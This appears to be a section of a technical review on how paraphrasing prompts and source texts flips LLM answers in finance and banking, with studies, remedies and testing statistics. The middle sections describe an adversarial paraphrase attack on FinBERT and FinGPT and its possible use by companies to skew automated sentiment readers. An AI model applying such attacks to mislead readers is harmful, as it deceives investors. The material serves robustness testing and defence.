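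In analysts' work, the wording of the document can vary as well as the wording of the request. One company writes "Revenue rose to $110 million from $100 million", and another writes "Revenue reached $110 million, against $100 million a year earlier". A model that scores sentiment, meaning how good or bad the news is, should score the two alike. A tester therefore needs variants of both the request and the source text. Source-text variants are harder to write than variants of a legal question, because a company's choice of words can be information. For example, an analyst would want a model to distinguish "We expect to repay the loan" from "We hope to repay the loan", although only one word differs.

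The output is often a number, such as a sentiment score, the probability that a share price will rise, or a profit forecast, so the tester has to decide how large a change counts as a different answer. For a forecast, the correct answer is known only later. A firm may also combine hundreds of outputs into one investment decision, so that errors in opposite directions cancel, which can't happen for a customer who asks a single question.

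### Forecasts that change while the average does not

*FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) contains the most direct test of how rewording affects forecasts. Its benchmark has four forecasting tasks for the Chinese, US and Hong Kong markets. An application has to predict a share's future price, rank companies in an industry by their returns, say whether a price will rise or fall after an event such as an earnings report, or predict a figure that a company has not yet published, such as its quarterly revenue. The researchers ran eight models inside research tools, which let a model search the web and look up market data before answering.

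The researchers tested rewording on only two of the tasks, price direction and unpublished company figures. They used GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now more than a year old, with two research tools, FinanceHarness and GPT-Researcher. The reworded requests had the same meaning as the originals, and the available evidence stayed the same. A separate test made small numerical edits, such as changing the number of decimal places, the units or an irrelevant figure. An answer counted as changed if a price direction switched between up and down, or if a company figure moved by more than a set tolerance.

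| Model | Research tool | Changed by rephrasing | Changed by numerical edits | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | FinanceHarness | 21.5% | 8.7% | −0.0020 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-Researcher | 23.7% | 9.2% | −0.0025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | FinanceHarness | 16.8% | 7.0% | −0.0015 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-Researcher | 18.8% | 7.8% | −0.0020 |

Rephrasing changed about 17% of the predicted directions and 23% of the company figures. The rate ranged from 10% for Claude on US events to 35% for GPT-4.1-mini on company figures in Hong Kong. Yet the average score (maximum 1) changed by less than 0.003 for every combination of model and tool.

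The last column averages the effects of rephrasing and the numerical edits, so it doesn't isolate either, and gains can offset losses. When the results are split by task and market, the score fell in 20 of 24 cases, so there may be a real but very small loss.

Liu and colleagues report no test in which they submitted the same request twice, so some of the changes may be noise between repeat runs. A research tool adds to that noise because a second search can return different pages. The numerical edits give a rough idea of how large the noise is, because they should have had almost no effect on the answers. Noise probably changed no more than about 7–9% of answers, and wording probably explains many of the other changes. This comparison is approximate because the two tests could use different tolerances.

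A tester who repeats this experiment also needs to give every wording the same documents from the same date. If the seed question runs on Monday and the variant runs a week later, the second search may find the outcome. In the FinForesight tests, Claude's score on the direction of US prices fell from 0.82 to 0.60 when the researchers blocked information from after the forecast date. No average score changed nearly as much when the questions were reworded.

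### How the changes cancel

Suppose an application predicts whether each of 100 share prices will rise or fall, and gets 60 right. An analyst rewords the request, and 20 of the predictions reverse:

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy is 60% both times, although one prediction in five has reversed, because the ten losses cancel the ten gains.

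When predictions reverse, accuracy stays at 60% only if wrong predictions reverse more often than right ones, as they do in the table (25% compared with 17%). If every prediction had the same 20% chance of reversing, the application would lose 12 of its 60 right answers and correct only 8 of its 40 wrong ones, and accuracy would fall to 56%. Near-ties would produce the higher reversal rate among wrong predictions, because when the application rightly puts the chance of a rise close to 50%, either prediction is almost equally likely to be correct.

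The stable average accuracy is weak evidence that the models understand the task, although Liu and colleagues take it as support for that view. An application that chose its answers by coin toss would reverse about half its predictions and still keep an average accuracy near 50%.

A forecast can also be stable because the model copied a number from its input. An application that always did this would pass most paraphrase tests without forecasting anything. In one of the paper's examples, the application received the Chinese property company Vanke's revenue for the second quarter of 2025 and had to predict revenue for the fourth. It returned the second-quarter figure unchanged, which was 6.5% below the true fourth-quarter figure and scored 0.93 out of 1.

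### A large portfolio and a single memo

An investment firm that scores 500 companies and buys the best hundred can tolerate a good deal of instability, provided that the errors are mostly unrelated to one another. Suppose that wording adds an error with a standard deviation of σ to each company's score, and that the errors for any two companies have a correlation of *ρ*. The error in the average of *N* scores then has a standard deviation of

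σ √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *N*)

If each company's error has a standard deviation (σ) of 0.2 and the errors are independent, the average error across 500 companies has a standard deviation of about 0.009, which is negligible. If the correlation between errors is only 0.1, that standard deviation is 0.064, and adding more companies hardly reduces it.

A firm usually applies one template to every document, so a phrase that lowers one company's score will tend to lower the others too. A uniform shift does no harm if the firm only ranks companies against each other, but it matters if the firm buys everything that scores above 0.3, or compares this quarter's scores with last quarter's after someone has edited the template.

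Changes in a model's predictions can cost a portfolio money even when accuracy stays the same. If a new prompt template reversed a fifth of the predictions and the firm traded on every reversal, it would pay for the trades with no reason to expect better returns.

A memo to one client has no such protection. The client reads one forecast about one company and never learns that a rephrased request would have produced the opposite. The same is true of a loan decision about a single borrower or advice on a single acquisition. For these uses, the firm should measure how many individual answers change. Roughly one answer in five changed in the FinForesight tests, and the firm would have learned almost nothing about those changes from average accuracy.

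### Paraphrases chosen to cause errors

Liu and colleagues reworded requests without trying to make the models fail, but earlier research reworded documents for that purpose. *Sentiment Spin* (2023) used GPT-3 to rewrite negative financial sentences, and the rewrites caused methods that count positive and negative keywords to fail in close to 99% of cases.

In *Battle of Transformers*, a Swiss Finance Institute working paper, Turetken and Leippold (2024) attacked FinBERT and FinGPT, two language models trained on financial text that label sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They used GPT-4o to write paraphrases and an embedding-based measure to choose among them. The attack was white-box, meaning it used information from inside the target model. It changed the predictions for a substantial share of the sentences in all three public datasets they tested.

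*How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, a commentary by tommijohnsen on the version of the study published in 2026, describes a test in which GPT-4o wrote 25 paraphrases of each sentence. The researchers favored paraphrases that were close to the original by GPT-4o's measure of similarity but far from it by the target model's. GPT-4o then checked that the sentiment had not changed, and the researchers tried up to three paraphrases per sentence. On sentences from FinBERT's training dataset, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% for FinBERT and from 99.2% to 78.5% for FinGPT.

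FinBERT changed its label for 30% of these sentences, and its accuracy fell by 26 points. It had started at 97% accuracy, so few corrections could offset the new errors. On the two datasets that were new to it, FinBERT changed its label for about half of the sentences.

According to tommijohnsen, many of the failures involved single words. FinBERT and FinGPT both relied on verbs such as "rose", and made mistakes when a paraphrase gave the same two figures without one. FinBERT also treated "fell" as bad news even when what fell was a loss. FinGPT's errors mostly changed positive labels to neutral, while FinBERT's more often changed them to negative. A trading program that followed the labels would close its position after FinGPT's error but might bet against the company after FinBERT's, which is a more expensive mistake.

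These results are now mainly of historical interest because both target models are far weaker than current general-purpose models. GPT-4o also checked its own paraphrases, so some label changes may reflect real changes in tone.

### How often, and whether ever

The sentiment study and FinForesight address different questions: how often an answer changes under ordinary rewording by someone with no stake in the result, and whether someone trying to change the answer can find a rewording that does.

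The two rates can be far apart. Suppose an ordinary paraphrase has a 2% chance of changing the label of a sentence. Someone who can try 25 paraphrases, each with an independent chance of success, will find one that works with a probability of

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40%

So attacks and ordinary rewording test different risks, and a model's result on one doesn't show how it would do on the other. Turetken and Leippold chose their paraphrases to cause errors, so the 26-point fall doesn't measure how often an editor's harmless changes would cause FinBERT to make errors. A later section covers a mathematical theory that researchers have since built on this study.

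The rate under ordinary rewording matters when a firm's own analysts phrase the requests, because they gain nothing from a wrong answer. The worst case matters when whoever writes the document could benefit from a wrong answer. A company's investor-relations staff choose every word of an earnings release, and many of its readers are now automated systems. tommijohnsen points out that a company could use the method to soften or reverse the sentiment these systems find in its statements. It could do so without saying anything false, so checking the facts would not reveal it.

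A bank that buys a sentiment service needs to know both the ordinary rate of answer changes and the worst case. It can estimate the ordinary rate from a random sample of paraphrases. It has to search deliberately for the worst case, and it should report how many attempts it made.

### Changes to the template, and changes to the question

Financial studies often use the term "prompt sensitivity" for prompt changes that go beyond wording. Zhang, Cao and Liao (2025) built *XFINBENCH*, a benchmark of 4,235 questions from graduate finance textbooks, and tested four prompt templates on a random 500 of them. The questions and the instructions for formatting the answer stayed the same. The templates differed in whether they began by telling the model it was a financial expert and whether they ended by telling it to think step by step.

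The best and worst templates differed in accuracy by 3.0 points for Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 for GPT-4o and 4.7 for GPT-4o-mini. The four models ranked in the same order under every template. The line about being an expert raised accuracy for three models but lowered it by 1.4 to 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 405B.

These differences are small, and chance may explain some of them. A gap of 3 points on 500 questions is a net change of 15 answers. If 100 answers had changed between two templates, with each as likely to be a gain as a loss, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 4 points. Zhang and colleagues report only averages, so far more than 15 individual answers could have changed.

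Neither added line changes the correct answer to a textbook question, so an application should pass an invariance test across all four templates. But the lines aren't paraphrases. Telling a model to reason step by step changes how it works on the problem, so a difference in accuracy may show only that the reasoning helped.

*Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (Mohsin, 2025) compares answers to ten different questions, so it can't show what rewording does. The study gave GPT-4, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini Pro, Perplexity and DeepSeek the business sections of 21 annual reports from seven large technology companies. Each model answered every question once per report, for a total of 1,050 answers. Mohsin describes the variation across the ten questions as sensitivity to how the prompt is formulated, but a question about a company's strategic goals and one about its competitive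 position should have different answers.

The study does measure how similar different models' answers were when they received the same report and questions. The average similarity of the answers' embeddings ranged from 0.71 for Amazon's 2024 report to 0.85 for Microsoft's 2023 report. These scores can't rule out contradictions between answers, and neither can the human ratings. The models' average ratings all fell between 3.92 and 4.08 out of 5, and the five raters agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance.

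### Assigned roles

Many firms begin their prompts by giving the model a role. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that role affects a judgment that should not depend on it. The researchers gave twelve models 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from S&P 500 companies and asked each model for two scores from −1 (bad news) to +1 (good news). The instructions said that the first, an evidence score, must not depend on the user or the role, while the second, a personalized score, could. The researchers then assigned the model one of nine investor roles, such as a short seller, who profits when a share price falls, or a long-only investor, who buys shares hoping they will rise.

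Across four roles with strong effects, the role changed the evidence score by 0.20 on average, from 0.02 for one of Google's Gemma models to 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B. Including weaker roles, such as an ordinary retail investor, would lower the average because they had little effect on most models.

The role also affected which passages the search retrieved. With DeepSeek-V3.1, 21% of the passages retrieved for the short seller came from the risk factors section, compared with 13.5% for the long-only investor. Asaad and colleagues repeated the test with the same eight passages for every role to separate the effect of the search from that of the reading. On average, 69% of the shift remained, so most of it came from how the models interpreted the same evidence.

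The worked example is Coca-Cola's quarterly report of October 2023, which describes $15.4 billion in cash and similar assets and a tax dispute that could cost $5.6 billion. The model scored the evidence in the same eight passages at +0.20 in the long-only role and −0.30 in the short-seller role. It also recommended buying in one role and selling in the other. The recommendations may reasonably depend on the investor, but the evidence scores should have matched.

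The gap between the two roles' evidence scores was 1.20 when each role ran its own search and 0.50 when both had identical passages. The researchers call the 0.50 the larger part of the disagreement, but it is only 42% of the 1.20. For this report, the search mattered more than the interpretation, unlike in the study as a whole. The example is also extreme, because the researchers chose the report with the widest gap between the two roles.

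Assigning a role changes the model's task as well as the prompt's wording. "You are an activist short-seller", for instance, comes with an instruction to look for hidden liabilities. The test is fair for the evidence score only because the prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the role when giving that score. Even then, the study measures how far scores move from a neutral analyst's score, which nobody has shown to be right.

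Unlike the changes in the FinForesight tests, the role's effect tends to go in one direction, so averaging over thousands of reports would not remove it. The short-seller role lowered the average evidence score in eleven of the twelve models and barely changed it in the twelfth, while the long-only role raised it in all twelve.

Companies can still be ranked despite this, as long as the firm uses the same role throughout. Across all roles and models, companies in the top fifth by evidence score outperformed those in the bottom fifth by about 3 percentage points over the following year. That figure may be too high, because the reports date from 2013 to 2024 and the models may have learned what happened next during training. When Liu and colleagues compared forecasts from before and after the models' training data ended, the earlier forecasts scored higher in 25 of 27 comparisons.

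A firm would run into trouble if it compared scores from different roles, as could happen if its credit and equity teams each wrote their own prompt. Describing the client's outlook in the prompt, instead of assigning it to the model as a role, reduced the short-seller effect by 51% to 87%, depending on the model. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the remaining shift was two to four times larger for companies worth less than $10 billion than for those worth more than $50 billion. An analyst who covers smaller companies should therefore test on those companies' reports, because results from the largest companies could make the application look steadier than it is.

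## What reduces answer flips

A bank that finds too many flips can change the text before the model reads it, ask the model or the customer more than once, retrain the model, or rely on it for less of the decision. Researchers have tested most of these remedies. Several stabilized averages more than individual answers, and some caused harm that the flip rate alone would not show.

### Rewriting every message in one style

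If wording changes the decision, a bank could try to standardize the wording first. Priest tested this on 500 of the held-out complaints, each written in 36 styles. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 18,000 versions in a plain, neutral, polite style with the events in order, under instructions to keep every fact, claim and request. It then chose a remedy for each rewritten complaint, and Jev scored the same rewrites.

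The rewriting nearly removed two of GPT-4o-mini's average gaps between groups. On a scale where each step from no action to money counts as one point, the education gap fell by 94%, from 0.031 to 0.002, and the status gap fell by 87%, from 0.024 to 0.003. The gaps in the share of versions that won money shrank proportionally less, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points for education and from 0.80 to 0.42 for status. A repeat on 100 complaints was too small to confirm these reductions.

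Two gaps in Jev's scores reversed after the rewriting. The scores had slightly favored older and college-educated styles, by 0.015 and 0.008, but afterward they favored younger and less educated styles, by 0.012 and 0.007. A bank that added this step to Jev would have replaced two small biases with opposite ones of about the same size.

Standardising the text did not make individual decisions detectably steadier. For GPT-4o-mini, the average difference between two versions of the same complaint fell from 0.147 to 0.138, which chance could explain, and for Jev it stayed at about 0.085. Priest suggests that a standardising rewrite is another paraphrase. It turns the 36 versions into 36 texts in a similar style rather than one identical text, so the decision can still depend on how they differ. In support of this explanation, only 799 of the 55,800 standardised texts in the whole experiment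 were word-for-word copies of another. The group gaps can still shrink because the rewriting removes much of what versions in the same style share, such as casual grammar.

Rewriting can also lose information. Two outside models checked 150 of the standardised texts, and at least one of them flagged a changed fact in 6.5%, but they agreed on only 0.2%. The texts also became less emotional, and distress can indicate a vulnerable customer. Priest therefore recommends giving the standardised text only to the automated decision and keeping the original for the case record and for human reviewers.

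### Asking several ways and taking a vote

An application can put each question to the model in several wordings and return the most common answer. If each wording gets the right answer with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

Voting raises the chance of a right answer from 0.9 to 0.97, leaves it unchanged at 0.5, and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.35. It therefore helps with questions that the application usually gets right, makes little difference to near-ties, and increases errors on questions that the application usually gets wrong.

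Priest had a model rewrite each version of a complaint in three standard styles (plain, formal and simple), got a decision on each rewrite, and took the majority decision. The probability that two versions of a complaint got different decisions on money fell from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev. The drop for GPT-4o-mini could be due to chance, and perhaps the drop for Jev could be too. The method took six model calls per complaint, three to rewrite and three to decide, instead of one.

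Averaging the three results on the remedy scale reduced the differences between versions by 18–19%, but a complainant receives a decision rather than an average score.

The gain was probably small for two reasons. All three rewrites started from the same version of the complaint, so they could share its quirks of wording, and the votes were not independent. Many flips also occur in close cases, where the formula predicts little benefit. Averaging Jev's probabilities over all six orders of the remedies did no better, lowering the rate of differing decisions from 3.3% to 3.2%.

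### Asking the customer

Asking the customer a question can supply a fact that they left out or got wrong, which voting can't do. Bakshi and colleagues had found that investment advice changes considerably with a client's stated willingness to take risk. They then tested whether one question could distinguish a mistaken answer from a real change of mind.

This test used 200 of the study's households and all seven models. Each model saw the client's earlier answer and a new answer one level away from it. The adviser asked which statement described the client's current attitude and, if it had changed, whether the change was deliberate. In one script, the client replied that they had misunderstood and the earlier answer still held. In another, the client confirmed the change. The table shows how far the recommended share in stocks moved, in percentage points, averaged over the models.

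| What the application did | Client's new answer was a mistake | Client had changed their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Advised at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Advised with a note that such answers are unreliable | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Asked one question first | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The remaining 1.9 points are about what repeat-run noise would produce, since submitting the same prompt twice moved the advice by 1.1 to 4.3 points, depending on the model. The note roughly halved the movement in both cases because it gives the model no way to tell a mistaken client from one who means what they say. In a separate test, the note raised the recommended stock allocation from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk.

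Asking the right question worked better than asking more questions. Adding the client's answers to three questions about hypothetical investments made most models' advice change less, but it also made the advice differ less from one client to another.

The clarifying question worked almost equally well when the researchers put it and the reply into a single prompt, so the benefit came from the information rather than the conversation. This is a best case, because the script supplied the question at the right moment and every reply was clear. A real client may answer "I'm not sure", and a real application may not detect when a question is needed. The exchange also had a side effect on one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which recommended 2.8 points less in stocks to clients whose answer had stayed the same.

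A bank's assistant should ask for any deciding fact the customer leaves out, as in "card got stolen last wk what do i owe". Asking won't help when two customers give all the facts in different words, because neither has anything to clarify.

### Training the model to be consistent

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained three small models to check their own answers against a paraphrase. The training data were multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and in two paraphrases, one by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choi counted Llama 3.1 8B as reliable on a wording if it chose the right option in all eight random orders, and kept only questions on which it was reliable in one or two of the three wordings. Each training example restated the question, included a paraphrase, and confirmed that the same option was still correct.

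Choi measured consistency by taking the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question, averaging it over the questions, and reporting the negative logarithm. The table converts those scores back into percentage points, so a smaller value means a more consistent model.

| Model and questions | Spread before | Spread after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
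| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 22.0 | 16.2 | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 26.4 | 20.1 | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 15.8 | 13.8 | 69.7% | 73.5% |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 15.1 | 16.3 | 34.4% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 13.9 | 13.2 | 80.2% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 4.5 | 3.5 | 94.2% | 95.1% |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases, but Llama became more consistent at mathematics while getting more answers wrong. Two features of the design probably exaggerate the benefit. At test time, the trained models received a prompt telling them to restate and check the question, while the untrained models received an ordinary one, so some of the gain may come from the prompt. Choi also chose questions because Llama was inconsistent on them, and almost any change to Llama would make it look more consistent on those. Llama did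 show the largest gains on general knowledge.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards*, a 2025 paper from the US bank Capital One and the University of Maryland, describes a training method for assistants that use document search. The model writes several answers to each of six paraphrases of a question, and the training rewards each answer for sharing words with the answers to the other paraphrases. It also rewards accuracy when a correct answer is available. On a set of trivia questions, agreement between Llama 3.1 8B's answers to different paraphrases rose from 78% to 91%, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 56% to 77%.

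Because the training had no correct answers to compare against, a model could earn the reward by giving everyone the same bland reply, so the researchers penalized it for moving too far from the original model. A bank would also need a better measure of agreement than word overlap, which barely distinguishes a $50 limit from a $500 one.

The same paper helps show how much of the inconsistency comes from the search. Before any training, paraphrases of one question often retrieved different passages. When the researchers gave every paraphrase the same passages, between a quarter and a half of the inconsistency disappeared, depending on the dataset. Making the search more consistent would therefore help on its own, but much of the inconsistency would remain.

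Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), looked at why training on many wordings doesn't reliably make a model consistent. Each training example produces a gradient, which indicates how much to raise or lower each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the gradients for at least two wordings had opposite directions on 57% of the parameters. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size.

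Prompt-TIES, one of Sadrieh's two methods, drops the smallest fifth of the parameter changes from each wording. For each parameter, it then picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. If three wordings produce changes of +3, +2 and −1, ordinary averaging gives +1.3 and Prompt-TIES gives +2.5. The other method, Prompt-DARE, drops changes at random.

Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, with new tasks and wordings. On the two smallest, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, both methods roughly halved the variance in scores between wordings of the same question, compared with other ways of training, but the Llama model lost some accuracy as a result. On the two models with eight billion parameters, the advantage disappeared. Sadrieh trained those with a cheaper technique that adjusts only a small set of added parameters,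 which a bank is more likely to be able to afford.

Prompt-TIES gave the same answer to every wording of four of the six difficult questions that Sadrieh examined by hand, but one of those consistent answers was wrong. The thesis also suggests that searching for one ideal prompt has limited value, because a wording that worked well for one question could fail on another. On average, 54% of the variation came from particular combinations of wording and question.

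### Taking wording out of the decision

Where a rule is precise enough to program, the model doesn't have to apply it. For the stolen card, the application could work as follows:

1. The model reads the message and fills in fixed fields: the type of card, the date the customer discovered the theft, and any circumstances that might have delayed the report.
2. The bank's records supply the date of notice and the date and amount of each disputed withdrawal.
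3. A program counts the business days and applies the formula in Regulation E.
4. A template turns the result into a reply.

Suppose our customer discovered the theft on a Monday and told the bank the following Monday, five business days later. The thief took $30 on Tuesday and $200 on Thursday. The program calculates the lesser of $500 and $30 + $200, which is $230, and the reply gives that as the most the customer can owe. Wordings that produce the same fields get the same answer.

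The program must also calculate the deadline correctly. In a CFPB example, a customer learns of a theft at 6 p.m. on a Friday. If Saturday is a business day and Sunday isn't, the deadline is 11:59 p.m. on Monday, not when the bank closes. The program must also check that the bank gave the customer certain disclosures, because under the rule in the eCFR the customer can't be held liable without them.

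Published examples can serve as test cases, but they may not catch every mistake. In an example from Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a thief steals a card on Monday and takes $35 on Tuesday. The customer learns of the theft on Wednesday, reports it on Friday, and may be liable for the $35. A program that wrongly counted the two-day reporting period from the theft, instead of from when the customer learned of it, would also return $35. Adding a $200 withdrawal on Thursday reveals the error, because the correct limit is then $50 but the faulty program returns $235.

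This design moves the risk of a flip to the first step. If the model reads "five business days" as "one" in some wordings, the program will apply the wrong limit. Even reading "five" as "four" would move our customer's discovery to Tuesday and bring Thursday's $200 inside the two days, so the limit would fall from $230 to $50. Extraction is still easier to test than a full answer, because a tester can compare each field with a known value without asking a lawyer.

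Fixed fields can also miss a fact that matters. Justia's *sec. 1693g*, the statute behind the rule, lists extended travel and hospitalization only as examples of circumstances that can lengthen the deadline. A program also cannot judge whether earlier notice would have prevented the later withdrawals. The application should pass such cases to a person.

It can do the same when the model's own answers disagree. In Priest's main study, asking GPT-4o-mini about each complaint in two of the 36 styles, and referring any disagreement over money, would have sent 3.8% of complaints to a person. Using all 36 would have sent 14.6% and taken 18 times as many calls. Unlike a vote, referral lets a person decide the close cases, but an answer that is wrong in every wording still goes out. Referral could also fall more heavily on some groups. Priest found no sign of this when referring the 20% of cases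 Jev was least certain about, though the test couldn't rule it out.

### Retesting after every change

A method can reduce answer flips on the tested wordings but fail to do so on others. One of the methods Sadrieh compared penalizes a model when its predictions differ between wordings. On the two Llama models, it produced the closest agreement of any method on familiar tasks and wordings, but it lost this advantage on new ones. Bakshi and colleagues warn that a developer could tune an adviser to pass their audit without improving the advice real clients get. They recommend that firms run the audit on their own returning clients.

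Testers can detect this problem by holding back some variants from developers. If the flip rate falls from 8% to 1% on the variants developers had seen but only to 7% on the held-back ones, the application has mostly learned the tested phrases.

Must-change tests guard against a repair that stops flips by making the application ignore what it reads. Priest checked for this by standardising two sets of complaints, one with a bank error added and the other with the fault moved to the customer. After standardising, the difference in remedies between the sets was 96–102% of its original size, so the rewriting had not weakened the response to the facts. A bank should rerun its must-change tests after any repair.

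A fair comparison also requires rerunning the unrepaired application on the same day as the repaired one, since the supplier may have changed the model since the first test. When Priest did this, about 3% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions on identical texts differed from its earlier ones, though the remedies did not become more or less generous overall. Without this check, a bank could mistake noise for the effect of its repair.

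The bank needs to repeat these tests when it replaces the model, because a fix that helps one model may harm another. The same rewriting shrank GPT-4o-mini's gaps but reversed two of Jev's. The bank should test the new model with and without the old fixes.

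## What a finite set of variants can and cannot show

Suppose the bank has repaired its assistant, rerun the perturbation set and found no flips. A report to management might then argue as follows:

1. The application passed every variant.
2. The variants represent how customers write.
3. The check would have caught a flip.
4. The application has not changed since the test.
5. Therefore, the application is robust to rewording.

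Any of the four premises can be false. Even if they are all true, the conclusion holds only in a limited sense.

### The premises one at a time

Testers usually run each variant only once. If a wording of the stolen-card question gets the wrong answer, "$50", in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Ten such wordings have a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of all passing. A tester can also produce a clean result by deciding, after the test, that each failing variant had changed the question's meaning. Some of those decisions will be right, but whoever makes them should not know which variants failed. Otherwise, the bank can claim only that the application correctly answered the variants the tester kept, on those runs.

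The variants may not resemble customers' messages. In Priest's complaint study, the choice of rewriting model explained more of the variation than any other source, so a clean result on one rewriting model's variants may not carry over to another's, let alone to customers' messages. The bank can still claim that the application handles the kind of wording this rewriting model produces.

A check that compares embeddings could miss a change from "$500" to "$50", and so could a tired reviewer. If a check catches 80% of flips, the true flip rate is the reported rate divided by 0.8. The bank can estimate the share its check catches by hiding deliberately wrong replies among the real ones. Without that estimate, a bank that finds no flips can claim only that it found none of the kind its check detects.

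The application may also have changed since the test, in which case the result applies to the old version. The supplier may have updated the model, or a colleague may have added a page to the documents the application searches. Resubmitting a sample of the variants every week would show whether the answers have changed by more than they normally vary between repeated runs.

"Robust" can mean that few customers will get a wrong answer because of their wording, or that no wording causes a wrong answer. A test that finds no failures can support the first claim but almost never the second.

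### Sixteen million wordings

The stolen-card question has 24 words. If 12 of them had four acceptable choices each, the question could be worded in 4¹² (about 16.8 million) ways, even without reordering sentences or misspelling anything. Testing them all at one per second would take 194 days. Ten variants would cover less than one in a million of these wordings.

This seems to make testing hopeless, but size alone is no objection if the tester draws wordings at random from the relevant population. Let *p* be the failure rate, meaning the probability that a randomly drawn wording gets a wrong answer. The probability that *n* independent draws all get right answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

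*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 300, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.99%. If the true failure rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such samples would be free of failures. This is the sense in which we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. The formula does not include the number of possible wordings, so the limit would be the same for 16.8 billion of them.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the general form of this method, which also handles samples that contain failures, to the probability that a model produces harmful text. The calculated limits can jump as the number of draws grows, so a bank should choose that number in advance. A tester who stops as soon as the limit looks low enough will tend to understate the failure rate.

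Drawing from the right population is harder. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language in which a tester specifies the population of prompts, and the software then draws from it independently. For a bank, the best population is usually its own chat log. A random sample of 300 messages from different customers supports a claim about customers who wrote in the period the log covers, whereas 300 variants from a language model support a claim about that model's output.

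A confidence threshold chosen on one set of questions can miss its target error rate by a wide margin on another. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) used school science questions to set a minimum stated confidence for accepting answers from each of five small models, aiming for at most 20% of accepted answers to be wrong. With the same thresholds, all five models exceeded that limit on questions about common misconceptions, by 1 to 31 percentage points.

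### Ten variants are not ten independent tests

Suppose a bank tests 200 questions with ten variants each, and all 2,000 replies are correct. If the replies were independent, the formula would put the failure rate below 0.15%. But ten variants of one question share the same facts and rule, and often the same retrieved passages. An application that answers the first nine correctly will probably answer the tenth correctly too, so the tenth adds little information.

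The within-question correlation, *ρ*, measures this dependence. It is 1 if all the variants of a question pass or fail together, and 0 if their results are unrelated. With *m* variants per question, *N* replies carry about as much information as

*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent replies. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 2,000 replies are worth 2,000 / 5.5, or about 364. The clean result then puts the failure rate below roughly 0.8%, more than five times the first figure.

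The bank can't estimate *ρ* from a test without failures, because every variant got the same result. It can instead use a value from an earlier test that had failures, or assume the worst case, *ρ* = 1, which counts each question once and gives a limit of about 1.5%.

Adding questions improves an estimate of the failure rate more than adding variants does. With 400 questions and five variants each, the bank still collects 2,000 replies, but at the same correlation they provide as much information as about 667 independent ones. Extra variants are more useful for finding which wordings of a question cause failures.

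### The average and the worst wording

An upper limit on the average failure rate does not show how badly the model does on the worst wording. If customers used all 16.8 million wordings equally often, a failure rate of 1% would mean about 168,000 wordings failed. Those wordings might be scattered at random, or they might all contain a phrase that customers from one region favor. If only one wording failed, 300 random draws would have about a 1 in 56,000 chance of including it.

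This matters most when, as with an earnings release, whoever chooses the words could benefit from a wrong answer.

### A theory of the worst nearby paraphrase

In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) ask how far the worst paraphrase near a sentence could move a classifier's output. Their theory grew out of the attack on FinBERT and FinGPT, the two financial sentiment models described earlier.

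The theory uses two models. The target model is the classifier under test, which turns a text *x* into a list of numbers, *e*_M(*x*), and uses them to assign a label. The proxy model is a separate embedding model that turns *x* into another list, *e*_P(*x*), which is used in place of a judgment about meaning. A paraphrase counts as close if its proxy numbers are within a distance *η*, called the budget, of the original's. The dangerous paraphrases are those that barely change the proxy's numbers but greatly change the target's.

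Calculus needs changes that can be as small as we like, and words do not change that way. The theory therefore represents rewordings near *x* by a vector *u* of *q* numbers, with *u* = 0 for the original sentence. For small *u*, the proxy's numbers change by about *J*_P*u* and the target's by about *J*_M*u*, where the matrices *J*_P and *J*_M hold the rates of change. The squared distances are then *u*ᵀ*Bu* for the proxy and *u*ᵀ*Au* for the target, where *B* = *J*_Pᵀ*J*_P, *A* = *J*_Mᵀ*J*_M, and ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. The worst ratio between them is

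λ\* = max (*u*ᵀ*Au*) / (*u*ᵀ*Bu*), over all *u* ≠ 0

The fraction is a generalised Rayleigh quotient. Its maximum, λ\*, is the top generalised eigenvalue, which is the largest λ for which *Au* = λ*Bu* has a nonzero solution *u*. The target's numbers can move by at most *η*√λ\* within the budget.

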